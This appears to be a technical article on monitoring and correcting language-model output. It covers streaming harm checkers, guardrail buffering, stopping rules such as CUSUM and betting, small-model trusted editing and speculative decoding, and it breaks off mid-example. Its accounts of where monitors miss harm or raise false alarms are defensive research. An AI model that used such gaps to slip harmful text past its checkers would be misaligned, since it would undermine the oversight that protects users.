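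The module learns from one label per answer. In the first of five passes through the training data, every token in a harmful answer has a target of 1. In later passes the targets increasingly follow the module's own earlier scores, so tokens that came before the score rose get lower targets. In one harmful answer, the average target for the first quarter fell from 1 to 0.06. In Wei and colleagues' test on 467 harmless and 533 harmful answers, changing the targets instead of keeping them at 1 reduced false alarms from 137 to 38 but increased missed harmful answers from 10 to 31.

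ADTGuard was also compared with other checkers on five test sets, after each checker was trained further on data from the same sources. Its F1 score was 0.6 to 5.1 points above that of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on four sets and 4.4 points below on the fifth. ADTGuard beat SentGuard by about 11 points on two sets, but there SentGuard had to judge the text every 10 tokens, even in the middle of a sentence. On the other three sets, where SentGuard could use its own boundaries, ADTGuard led by 1.8 points on one and 1.2 on another, and trailed by 1.7 on the third. These results give little reason to think that checking every token is more accurate than checking every sentence.

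The two designs also spread the delay differently. ADTGuard pauses generation between tokens to run its module. With a large model that generated about 53 tokens a second, this delayed the first token by 24 milliseconds and added 2.33 milliseconds per token overall. An answer of 1,024 tokens took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3, or 12% longer. A 400-token answer would end 0.9 seconds late, compared with 0.1 seconds for the sentence buffer in the table, but its first words would appear almost immediately. Few readers would notice the slower pace, since 47 tokens a second is still much faster than people read.

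Harmful text can reach the reader even when every token is checked before release. Wei and colleagues give the example of a request for euphemistic jokes about someone's weight. The full answer would have been 236 tokens long, and the score first passed 0.5 at token 105, a formatting mark. By then the service had released four personal taunts. The alarm held back six more. Wei and colleagues chose this case to illustrate a successful intervention, so it doesn't show how often alarms come this late. Their F1 scores don't measure that either, because an alarm counts the same wherever it comes in the answer.

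A service could reduce this exposure by holding back more text than the check requires. If it scored every token but always held back the latest 50, the reader would have seen 55 tokens instead of 104 when the alarm came at token 105. At 50 tokens a second, every reader would wait one second at the start.

### The choice in two developer toolkits

Developers can also use a toolkit that does the buffering. OpenAI Guardrails and NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails both check the complete answer before showing any of it, unless the developer turns on streaming. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* recommends the default where compliance is critical, and streaming for low-risk applications that need speed. With streaming on, the checks run while the text is appearing, and OpenAI warns that prohibited content "may briefly appear". There is no option to release the answer one checked chunk at a time.

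NVIDIA's toolkit offers that option. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the toolkit by default checks chunks of 200 tokens and shows each chunk to the reader before checking it, but a setting can reverse that order. In the poaching answer, the first 200 tokens contain the 60-token condemnation and 140 of the guide's 240 tokens, so the reader would have more than half the guide before the first check began. If each chunk were checked first, the reader would see none of the guide, but at 50 tokens a second the opening condemnation would also be held for 4.1 seconds and then blocked.

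NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* advises chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay, but the checker can miss violations that extend over more than one chunk because it sees only the new chunk and the 50 tokens before it. With 200-token chunks, for example, the second check covers tokens 151 to 400 and leaves out the start of the answer. SentGuard's checker reads the whole prefix every time, so it can use chunks of 10 tokens without losing context, but this takes more computation.

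NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports that, over 20 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o, the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. But the test used the default setting, which shows text before checking it. A service that held each chunk until it was checked would save less time, and would save none on answers under 200 tokens.

### Text can't be recalled, but an action can wait

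An application can delete text from the screen after an alarm, but the reader may already have read or copied it. A program receiving the text may have stored it or acted on it. Frost therefore requires the check to come before the chunk that completes a forbidden pattern is released. NVIDIA's toolkit sends an error message when a check fails and leaves the application to deal with text it has already shown. Portkey, whose software passes requests from applications to language models, checks streamed answers only after the stream has ended. The results arrive as an extra message and don't trigger a refusal or a new attempt.

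The service can still block an agent's command until it runs. Akka's *Streaming and flow control* describes a system that sends text to the user once it has passed the check but holds tool calls, which are the agent's requests to run other programs. The service should hold the whole command, since a command to delete a folder may be routine or disastrous depending on the folder name at the end.

The delay also matters less here. A 100-token command takes 2 seconds to write at 50 tokens a second, so a 0.1-second check makes that step 5% longer. The operator could allow a larger checker a full second to examine a risky command, since no one is waiting to read it word by word. The check must finish before the command runs, because a sent email is as hard to take back as text already shown on a screen. Akka's system blocks the output if a required check fails or takes too long, on the reasoning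 that a check that let everything through under heavy load would stop working when it was most needed.

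## When should suspicious scores stop the output?

A checker that scores every token of a 1,000-token answer has 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to end the answer. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless tokens and its errors are independent of each other. The chance that it flags a harmless answer somewhere is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

To stop only 0.1% of such answers, it could wrongly flag only about one token in a million.

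Scores of neighbouring tokens are correlated because the tokens share almost all of their context. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) measured a correlation of 0.94 for a detector of hallucinations, which are statements that a model makes up. About 22 tokens provided as much information as one independent score. By that measure, 1,000 tokens amount to about 45 independent scores, and the chance of a false alarm falls from the 9.5% expected if all the scores were independent to about 0.5%. This is only a rough guide, because the measure describes averages and false alarms come from rare peaks. The checker still flags as many harmless tokens, but they cluster in fewer answers. Whatever the correlation, the chance of a false alarm can't exceed 1,000 times 0.01%, or 10%.

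### One threshold for the whole answer

An operator can avoid these calculations by counting false alarms per answer instead of per token. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a harmless answer triggers a false alarm exactly when its highest score passes the threshold. The operator therefore runs the checker on a sample of harmless answers, notes the highest score in each and sets the threshold above nearly all of those scores. Long answers and correlated scores need no separate correction, because the sample already contains both.

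Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a simple formula for how many of the sampled answers may trigger an alarm. If F out of n harmless answers do, and the target false alarm rate is ε, the threshold is acceptable when

(F + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 harmless answers, up to nine may trigger an alarm if the target false alarm rate is 1%, and none may if it is 0.1%. The guarantee holds on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold that is too low. A stricter procedure from Sadhuka and colleagues limits this risk. It needs at least 2,995 harmless answers to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is at most 0.1%.

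Both guarantees hold only if the answers in use resemble the sample, so a threshold set on cooking questions guarantees nothing about medical ones. The operator can instead use a sample of harmful answers to limit misses, but then has to accept whatever false alarm rate results. When Schirmer and colleagues did this for a checker of mathematical solutions, low miss rates came with high false alarm rates.

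### Waiting for more than one bad score

Li and colleagues' rule for SCM ends the answer once k tokens score above the threshold. As k grows, precision rises from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. About 44% of the answers in their dataset are harmful, so these figures imply that the false alarm rate drops from about 15% to 1.5% while the miss rate rises from 1% to 9%.

The k tokens don't have to be consecutive, and the count never goes down, so longer answers are more likely to be stopped by mistake. Suppose a checker wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, independently, and k is 3. A harmless answer of 300 tokens then has a 0.4% chance of being stopped, but one of 3,000 tokens has a 58% chance. A value of k that works for chat replies can therefore stop too many harmless long reports.

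A checker can require consecutive flagged tokens before stopping the output, as Qwen3Guard-Stream does with two, so that scattered errors don't add up. This helps less when errors are correlated. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of harmless tokens and its errors are independent, it flags both tokens in a given consecutive pair 0.01% of the time. If a wrong flag on one token is followed by a wrong flag on the next 60% of the time, it flags both 0.6% of the time.

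A single low score in the middle of a harmful passage also restarts the wait. The method in *Sanitize Your Responses* avoids this by averaging the harm scores over a window of recent tokens and interrupting the answer when the average passes a threshold, but the averaging delays the alarm. None of these rules limits false alarms by itself, but the operator can calibrate any of them on whole harmless answers, as with a single threshold.

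### Adding up the evidence

Counting flagged tokens treats a score just above the threshold the same as a score near 1. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, gives each score a weight. It compares how common the score is in harmful text, p₁, with how common it is in harmless text, p₀, and adds the logarithm of the ratio to a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(p₁(scoreₜ) / p₀(scoreₜ)))

The output stops when the running total S reaches a limit h. S resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero. Without this reset, a long harmless opening would push S far below zero, and a later harmful passage would have to offset that before it could stop the output.

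In a betting process, which never resets, a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets at every step that the text is harmful. Each score multiplies the gambler's wealth by p₁/p₀, the score's probability if the text is harmful divided by its probability if the text is harmless. If the text is harmless, the average factor is 1 and the game is fair. Ville's inequality says that in a fair game, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) traces the inequality to Ville's early work on gambling. If the chance were higher, the gambler could quit on reaching 1/α and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in a fair game. To wrongly stop at most 0.1% of harmless answers, the operator stops the output when the wealth reaches 1,000. This limit holds however long the answer is and however often the checker scores it.

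The table follows an invented answer of ten 30-token windows, with harm starting in window 7. To keep the arithmetic simple, the checker distinguishes only high scores (0.6 or more) from low ones. It gives high scores to 8 out of 15 harmful windows and 1 out of 15 harmless ones, so a high score multiplies the wealth by 8 and a low one halves it. In base-2 logarithms, the CUSUM rises by 3 after a high score and falls by 1 after a low one. The wealth limit of 512 matches the CUSUM limit of 9, since 2⁹ is 512.

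| Window | Score | Single score above 0.9 | CUSUM, limit 9 | Wealth, limit 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | continue | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.10 | continue | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.92 | **stop** | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.15 | | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.10 | | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.20 | | 0 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.75 | | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.80 | | 6 | 16 |
| 9 | 0.70 | | 9, **stop** | 128 |
| 10 | 0.85 | | | 1,024, **stop** |

The single threshold stops the answer in window 3, while it is still harmless. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would prevent that but let the whole harmful passage through. The CUSUM stops the answer in the third harmful window. Betting takes one window longer because the harmless opening has reduced the wealth to 0.25. If the answer had begun with 20 more low-scoring windows, the CUSUM would still need only three high scores in a row, but betting would need eleven.

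The CUSUM raises the alarm earlier but has a weaker guarantee against false alarms. Betting stops at most one harmless answer in 512, or 0.2%, whatever its length. The CUSUM in effect starts a new bet at every window, and each bet has up to a 1 in 512 chance of reaching the limit. For a harmless answer of ten windows, the total chance of a false alarm is therefore up to 10 in 512, or 2%, and it grows with length. In an endless harmless text, this CUSUM would be certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

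The CUSUM's limit controls the average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm in harmless text. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove in *E-detectors* that for a CUSUM built from fair bets, a limit of 512 gives an average run length of at least 512 steps. But a long average run length doesn't necessarily make a false alarm unlikely in any one answer. For example, a rule that stopped half of all harmless answers at the first window and never stopped the rest would have an infinite average run length.

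The betting and CUSUM guarantees both require each bet to be fair given all earlier scores, and correlated scores can break this condition. If one high score makes another likely even in harmless text, multiplying by 8 both times counts much of the same evidence twice. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own monitor, whose settings reflect average behaviour in healthy text, not what is likely after a particular history. Sadhuka and colleagues instead estimate the ratio for the whole sequence of scores so far. Because this estimate can also be wrong, they offer a version that replaces the limit 1/α with one calibrated on successful runs.

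### Do the elaborate rules work better?

Sadhuka and colleagues tested their betting method on six datasets, using it to detect when an AI agent's attempt at a task was going to fail. It caught more failing attempts than simple thresholds did, and earlier.

Schirmer and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about betting when they compared two versions of it with a single calibrated threshold, using the same scores. On answers from Li and colleagues' dataset, scored by the 1.5-billion-parameter SCM, the single threshold caught nearly all the harmful answers, more than betting did, and raised its alarms earlier. On conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies, scored by an older classifier, a betting version caught the most, but less than 80%. The single threshold was again faster. This speed comparison is less fair, because it covers only the cases that each rule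 caught, and a rule that misses the difficult cases can look fast.

The quality of the scores seems to matter more than the stopping rule. SCM was trained on data from the same dataset it was tested on, while the older classifier had no training for that task. Itkin's experiments with hallucinations separate the two effects. A simple linear score took an average of 30.8 tokens to detect a hallucination, counting only the ones it caught. A more flexible score cut this by 12.9 tokens, and adding a CUSUM to that score cut another 4.5. The fastest detector took 11.5 tokens but caught only 24% of the hallucinations, even though it was allowed an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens and a typical answer had about 120.

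### Going back instead of stopping

An alarm can also send the model back to an earlier point. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that solves math problems and sometimes gets stuck in loops. The monitor is a program that scores 64 tokens at a time, moving forward 32 tokens after each score, based on the model's uncertainty and repeated phrases. It compares each score with scores from healthy solutions at a similar position, turns the result into a betting factor and adds the factor's logarithm to a running total that can reset. After an alarm, the program goes back to 64 tokens before the most recent reset, deletes everything after that point and lets the model continue with settings that discourage repetition.

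On 500 problems from the MATH-500 test, each attempted three times, accuracy rose from 54.73% to 56.40%, with 5% more tokens generated. The program intervened in 22.6% of attempts, turning 53 wrong answers into right ones and 28 right ones into wrong ones. Random interventions gave an accuracy of 54.60%, though they occurred in only 9.4% of attempts. Accuracy did not improve on the harder Omni-MATH problems, where it was 16.67% before and 16.60% after.

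The CUSUM itself may have contributed little. In a smaller comparison with one attempt per problem, the full monitor and a version without the reset each got 281 answers right, but the full monitor raised more alarms. A version that always went back 1,024 tokens got 284 right.

The study also shows that such a limit may not guarantee a low false-alarm rate. For MATH-500, the limit was 11.43 in natural logarithms, or a gambler's wealth of about 92,000. If the bets had been fair, a healthy solution with 140 windows would have had at most a 0.15% chance of reaching it, but 3 of 62 healthy solutions (4.8%) did. On Omni-MATH, Ettifouri and colleagues had to raise the limit to 47.69, a wealth of about 5 × 10²⁰, to get a similar rate. They warn that their overlapping windows don't meet the conditions for Ville's inequality, and they describe the limit as "not a theoretical false-alarm certificate".

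### How much of the answer survives

The rules so far either let an answer through or stop it, but a stopped answer can still be useful if most of it has already reached the reader. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, measure this. In their notation, a function g looks at the first t tokens and returns 1 if the service may show the next token and 0 if it must stop. The halting step is

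ρ = min{t ≥ 0 : g(x₁ … xₜ) = 0} + 1

with ρ = ∞ if g never returns 0. The served output is the whole answer if ρ is infinite, and the tokens x₁ … x_ρ₋₁ otherwise. If g first returns 0 after the 60 tokens of condemnation in the poaching answer, ρ is 61. The reader gets the condemnation, and the service withholds token 61.

LEMON, a checker, reads the large model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. These patterns are similar enough across models that LEMON can check a model it wasn't trained on. In a timing test on Llama-2-13B, it added 6 to 8% to generation time. To detect hallucinations, it scores windows of eight tokens and stops the answer when its confidence falls below a threshold.

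In question answering with Llama-2-13B, one setting served 90% of the text and cut the share of hallucinated text by more than 43%. It left 73% of answers complete. All the missing text came from the other 27%, so those answers lost an average of 37% of their length.

This is one of LEMON's best cases. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also calculated the average hallucination rate of the served text across all threshold settings, for six models and three tasks. LEMON's two versions averaged 8.9 and 9.1, against 12.3 for a rule based on the probabilities that the large model assigned to its own tokens. But when Qwen2.5-3B turned data into text, LEMON's rate was between 19.8 and 19.9 and the probability rule's was 19.8, so the more complicated checker brought no improvement.

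### Most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 answer in 10,000 is harmful, and a checker catches 95% of harmful answers and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million answers, 100 are harmful and the checker catches 95 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of correct alarms is

95 / (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

An operator who stops the output at every alarm would therefore cut off more than ten harmless answers for each harmful one. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be correct. If only 1 answer in 10,000 were harmful, SCM's precision at high k would fall from 0.98 to about 0.006, even with the same error rates.

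Schirmer and colleagues list two alternatives to stopping outright: passing the case to a stronger checker and asking a person to review it. If a second checker confirmed 95% of the correct alarms and cleared 95% of the false ones, 64% of the final alarms would be correct, but the system would miss five more harmful answers. This calculation assumes that the second checker is just as accurate on the cases that misled the first. If both learned from similar data, they may raise many of the same false alarms.

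Whether 9% is enough to justify an immediate stop depends on how bad each mistake would be. With these numbers, stopping at the first alarm is worthwhile if letting one harmful answer through is worse than stopping about 11 harmless ones. That may be true of instructions for making a weapon, but probably not of a rude joke. The operator can use two thresholds, a high one that stops the output immediately and a lower one that sends the answer for a second check.

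## Can a small model rewrite a larger model's text without spoiling it?

Suppose again that a checker flags 95 harmful answers and 198 harmless ones out of 10,000. If the operator blocks them all, 198 people lose a good answer. Suppose a small model rewrites the flagged answers instead, and it spoils one in ten of the harmless ones and leaves the harm in one in ten of the harmful ones. Then about 20 people lose a good answer, but about 10 harmful answers that blocking would have stopped reach readers.

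AI safety researchers proposed trusted editing for code, but much of the evidence on how well small models edit larger models' text comes from research on correcting mistakes and making harmful answers safe.

### From the alarm back to the large model

An editing system detects a problem, locates the passage, rewrites it and returns the new text to the large model, which carries on as if it had written that text itself. Knowing exactly where the error is helps only a little. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o-mini corrected 11.4% of wrong solutions at the first attempt when hints marked suspicious tokens, and 8.9% when they marked whole steps.

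A system can have the large model rewrite its own text, since it is a more capable editor than the small model. *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents* (2026) does this for podcast scripts based on a document. When a trained detector flags a speaker's turn as unfaithful to the document, the large model rewrites that turn before starting the next one. The new version isn't checked again. That may be acceptable for accidental errors, but if the large model is untrusted, the replacement is as suspect as the original.

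*From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested how an edit affects the text that follows it. The study used 111 answers to obscure factual questions in which a model had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When the researchers replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue, the share of answers with further errors fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Substituting a different wrong fact reduced further errors about as much, so a clean continuation is not evidence that the edit was right. The checker also has to keep reading after an edit, since almost half of the corrected answers went wrong again.

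### The early editors

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained small editors for three tasks: writing short programs that solve arithmetic problems, writing sentences that contain given words, and continuing a text without offensive language. For arithmetic, both the model that wrote the drafts and the editor had 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers collected several drafts per problem, ran them to see which were correct, and trained the editor to turn a wrong draft into a right one. They chose each training pair with a probability proportional to

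exp(α × improvement + β × similarity)

The similarity term favors corrections that stay close to the draft. In one example, a program calculates how many minutes someone spends grooming two dogs in a month, although the question asks for hours. The editor adds a line that divides by 60 and leaves the calculation alone.

On a mix of four arithmetic datasets, the drafts were right 49.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.5% when the editor rewrote every draft, and to 78.2% when it rewrote only the wrong ones. The 4.7-point difference comes from right answers that the editor spoiled, about one in ten of the right drafts. On a harder set of school problems, by the same calculation, it spoiled about one in three.

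These rates matter more as the large model improves. If a share a of the drafts is right, and the editor fixes a share f of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the right ones, editing everything helps only if

a < f / (f + s)

Welleck and colleagues also applied their editor to a version of GPT-3 that was about 130 times larger and got 84.9% of the mixed problems right. The editor fixed about 40% of GPT-3's wrong answers, raising accuracy to 90.9%. In this test, however, it rewrote only wrong answers, which the researchers identified by checking them against the solutions. A deployed editor would not have those solutions. If it edited every answer and spoiled one in ten of the right ones, as it did with the smaller model, GPT-3's score would drop to about 83%. At those rates, editing every answer would help only if the larger model's accuracy were below about 80%.

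The result for offensive language doesn't have this problem, because the editor rewrote every text. When GPT-2 wrote the drafts, editing cut the share of prompts that produced at least one offensive text in 25 attempts from 52% to 2.6%, with little loss of fluency. However, the same automatic scoring service supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so part of the gain may reflect that service's quirks.

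A year later, *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs* (Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues, 2023) introduced LMCOR, a 250-million-parameter editor that reads the task and five drafts from a large model, then combines and corrects them. The large model was Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM, except in translation, where it was a 2.9-billion-parameter model. The table also shows the small model's scores when the researchers trained it to do the task without drafts. All scores measure agreement with human-written references, so higher is better.

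| Task | Training examples | Large model alone | Small model alone | Large model edited by LMCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar (F0.5) | 60,000 | 59.9 | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Describing restaurants from data (ROUGE-L) | 35,000 | 45.6 | 52.8 | 53.4 |
| Summarizing articles (ROUGE-L) | 204,000 | 22.4 | 31.4 | 30.7 |
| Translating English to German (BLEU) | 200,000 | 17.3 | 23.3 | 25.2 |

LMCOR improved on the large model's output in all four tasks, but in three of them the small model alone was already better than the large one. The large model had seen only one to five examples of each task, while the small one had seen tens of thousands. In summarization, the large model's drafts made the small model slightly worse. Much of the improvement therefore comes from replacing the large model's text with the work of a model trained for the task.

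The advantage disappeared when the large model was good at the task. Vernikos and colleagues applied the same grammar editor to PaLM models of other sizes without retraining it. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 48.6 to 61.9 but lowered the 540-billion-parameter model's score from 65.4 to 65.2. When the editor had one draft to work from instead of five, the largest model's score fell to 63.6.

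In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained editors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters for general conversation and safety. They collected several open models' answers to 27,000 questions and had GPT-4, Llama2-70B-Chat and human annotators revise them, which produced about 50,000 training examples. Each editor first practiced copying answers unchanged, then learned to correct them. The copying stage improved the results, presumably because an editor must also learn when to leave a text alone.

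Ji and colleagues tested the editors on 11 models, including GPT-4. For the 7-billion-parameter editor, they report average gains of 68.9% in helpfulness and 23.8% in harmlessness. The 68.9% figure matches the average for two dialogue tests. On the safety questions used for the harmlessness figure, helpfulness rose by 21.9%. On one of the two sets of safety questions, editing made Llama2-70B-Chat's answers 6.6% less helpful.

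GPT-4's answers became safer and more helpful, partly because the editor added information where GPT-4 had refused. GPT-4 had written some of the revisions the editor learned from, so this doesn't show that a small model can find such improvements by itself. An operator who trains an editor this way relies on the strong models that supplied the examples.

### Editing sentence by sentence

Aligner rewrites the answer only once it is complete, so the reader sees nothing until then. *Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea during generation. The large model writes a sentence, a small editor copies or rewrites it, and the large model continues from the edited version. The first words appear in a tenth of the time Aligner takes. Because each new sentence builds on improved text, the editor doesn't have to produce the whole answer itself.

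The main test used a 2-billion-parameter editor on Llama2-70B-chat. GPT-4 compared the edited answers to the originals, and the score is the edited answers' share of wins minus their share of losses. Lou and colleagues report 41.2% for helpfulness and 36.0% for harmlessness after seven rounds of editing. These scores depend heavily on the number of rounds. After three, helpfulness was 76.1% and harmlessness 9.7%. In six of the eleven settings, the edited answers lost more often than they won on harmlessness, by as much as 32.7 points. Lou and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to unstable evaluation, and the later drop in helpfulness to answers becoming too long. An operator can't rely on the best setting if similar settings make the answers more harmful.

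The results in mathematics were steadier but smaller. On problems from the three easiest levels of the MATH dataset, an 8-billion-parameter editor raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5 points. A 70-billion-parameter editor raised it only slightly more, by 3.6 points after 15 rounds.

### When the editor is part of the large model

Every edit costs time, because a separate editor has to process the text before changing it. Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, avoid much of this cost. Their framework, from IBM Research and the University of California, Santa Cruz, runs the editor on the large model's own weights with the help of adapters. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

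W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 16, A and B together contain 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

An ordinary adapter changes the keys and values of every token, so the model has to process the whole text again. IBM's adapters take effect only after a special marker in the text, so they can reuse the stored keys and values of everything before it. In a test with five-turn conversations, the wait for the first token stayed constant with IBM's adapters, but grew as the conversation got longer with ordinary ones. Campbell and colleagues expect a speedup of 7 to 20 times, but they take that figure from earlier work on such adapters.

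One adapter, the router, classifies a finished reply as harmless or as containing one of six types of harm. If the reply is harmful, the router activates the adapter for that type, which writes a corrected reply. The router's F1 score was above 80 on three safety datasets. Two larger language models then compared the corrections with the original replies. The table shows how often the correction won on the SafeRLHF dataset for a 2-billion-parameter Granite model, with Llama 70B as the judge.

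| Type of harm | Router and adapters | Adapters without the router | Same model with only an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Profanity | 91% | 100% | 100% |
| Sexual content | 76% | 93% | 93% |
| Social bias | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Unethical behaviour | 93% | 100% | 99% |
| Violence | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The trained adapters did no better than the same model with a written instruction to remove the harm. The full system did worse, perhaps because the router sometimes chose the wrong adapter. The judges also considered only harm, so a polite refusal could beat a harmful reply without answering the question. The training data encourages such replacements because each "correction" in it is a different, safe answer to the same request, not an edit of the harmful one.

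The framework can catch harm that a model produces by accident, but it isn't an independent checker. More than 99% of the editor's weights typically belong to the model it corrects, and it reads the text through that model's stored keys and values. If the large model has learned to treat some harmful advice as normal, the editor starts with the same misconception. The editor is also about as capable as the large model, so it can't be trusted on the usual grounds that a small model is too limited to hide deliberate harm. A separate editor would avoid this dependence on the large model, but it would be slower because it couldn't use the large model's stored keys and values.

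### Changing one line or rewriting everything

An editor that doesn't understand a passage can delete something valuable or keep something harmful. Suppose a large model writes this function for an online shop:

```
def send_receipt(order):
    total = sum(item.price for item in order.items)
    total = round(total * 1.2, 2)
    log("receipt sent", order.id, order.email)
    send(order.email, total)
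```

The checker flags the call to `log`, which copies the customer's email address into a file where it doesn't belong. The minimal edit removes `order.email` from that line. An editor that rewrites the whole function might produce this instead:

```
def send_receipt(order):
    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        total += item.price
    send(order.email, total)
```

The rewrite keeps the address out of the log, but it also removes the record that the shop sent a receipt. It drops the factor of 1.2 that added 20% sales tax too, so a customer who owes 36 euros gets a receipt for 30. A test that checks only for leaked addresses would pass both versions. An editor could also make the opposite mistake by storing the address in a variable called `contact` and logging that, which removes the suspicious word but keeps the leak.

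Even strong models change far more than they need to. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 short Python functions, so that they knew the smallest possible fix. For one bug that needed a single changed line, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both repairs passed the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues measure the excess as

excess = d(repair, buggy code) − d(smallest fix, buggy code)

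Here d is the number of token changes between two versions, divided by the length of the longer one. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195, or roughly 20 unnecessary token changes per 100 tokens. Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average to 0.131 and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 points. Larger models didn't consistently make fewer unnecessary changes. In one family, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

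Asking for minimal changes doesn't solve the problem, though. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, leading models passed more than 76% of the tests, but their edits had a precision below 45% even with that instruction. Models may be especially prone to over-editing when they work on another model's output. *CROCODIL* (2026) reports that four models changed code by other models more than they changed their own in 14 of 16 pairings. Training with a penalty for large edits roughly halved the changes that a 7-billion-parameter model made, and the model also passed more tests on code by other models.

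For a safety editor, however, a larger edit is sometimes better than the smallest one. The smallest edit keeps almost all of the untrusted model's text, including any harm the checker missed, which a full rewrite might remove by chance. A minimal edit therefore makes sense when the operator trusts the checker to have found all the harm, and a larger one when the operator doesn't and can accept some loss of quality.

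The kind of damage also depends on the editor. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that deletions made up 70 to 73% of the damage that GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano did to documents. For the stronger Claude 4.6 models, deletions made up 22 to 27%, and most of the damage was altered content. Damage from weak editors may therefore be easier to detect, because a program can easily spot a missing paragraph but not a wrong number.

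### What special training leaves open

Most of the successful editors were trained specifically for the tasks they were tested on. Welleck et al., Vernikos et al., and Lou et al. trained a separate editor for each kind of task, and IBM trained a separate adapter for each type of harm. When researchers moved an editor to a different large model, they kept the task the same. Aligner covers a wider range, but its training examples came from conversations and safety questions.

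Such training needs thousands of flawed texts with good corrections. These are easy to collect for grammar or offensive language, but not for a large program or a research plan, where finding one flaw may take an expert a day. Even if someone marks the flaw, a small editor may be unable to correct it. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that small editors have trouble with very difficult inputs unlike their training data.

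An operator who uses a small model to edit a larger model's text needs to know how often the editor spoils text that was already good. The studies mostly report average improvement, which can hide this damage when the original answers are poor. Aligner's test on questions about common misconceptions gives some indication, because GPT-4 already answered many of them well. The 7-billion-parameter editor made GPT-4's answers 1.2% less reliable on that test.

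## Can a small model steer the choice of each token?

A small model can edit a passage after it is written, but it can also act earlier, after the large model computes probabilities for the next token and before one is chosen. Speculative decoding already uses small models at this stage to save time. Steering uses much of the same method, but the small model has to influence what the text says.

### How speculative decoding works

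A large model spends much of each step loading its parameters from memory, so checking several tokens takes hardly longer than writing one. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use this to speed it up. The small model writes a few tokens, and the large model computes its own probabilities for all of those positions at once. The software then goes through the proposed tokens in order. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability

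min(1, p/q)

A token always passes if the large model considers it at least as likely as the small model did. If the small model proposes a token twice as often as the large model would, it passes half the time. At the first rejection, the software discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to

max(0, p − q)

The replacement is therefore always a token that the small model proposes too rarely.

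These two steps together reproduce the large model's probabilities exactly. The chance that the small model proposes a given token and the software accepts it is q × min(1, p/q), which equals min(p, q). Adding this up over the whole vocabulary gives the acceptance rate β, so a rejection has probability 1 − β. The quantities max(0, p − q) are the same as p − min(p, q), and they also add up to 1 − β. The chance that the token appears as a replacement is therefore

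(1 − β) × (p − min(p, q)) / (1 − β) = p − min(p, q)

Adding the two chances gives p.

The small model thus affects only the speed. If it proposes k tokens and each passes with probability β, one run of the large model produces, on average, 1 + β + β² + … + βᵏ tokens. With β = 0.6 and k = 5, that is 2.4 tokens instead of one. In a translation test, Leviathan and colleagues used a model with 77 million parameters to propose tokens for one with 11 billion. About 62% of the proposals passed, and the large model generated text 2.6 times as fast as it did alone.

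### Swapping the roles

An operator who trusts only the small model might swap the roles, so the large model proposes tokens and the small one verifies them. Suppose the answer about poaching has reached "However," and there are three possible next tokens.

| | "for" | "rangers" | "many" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's probability (q) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Small model's probability (p) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
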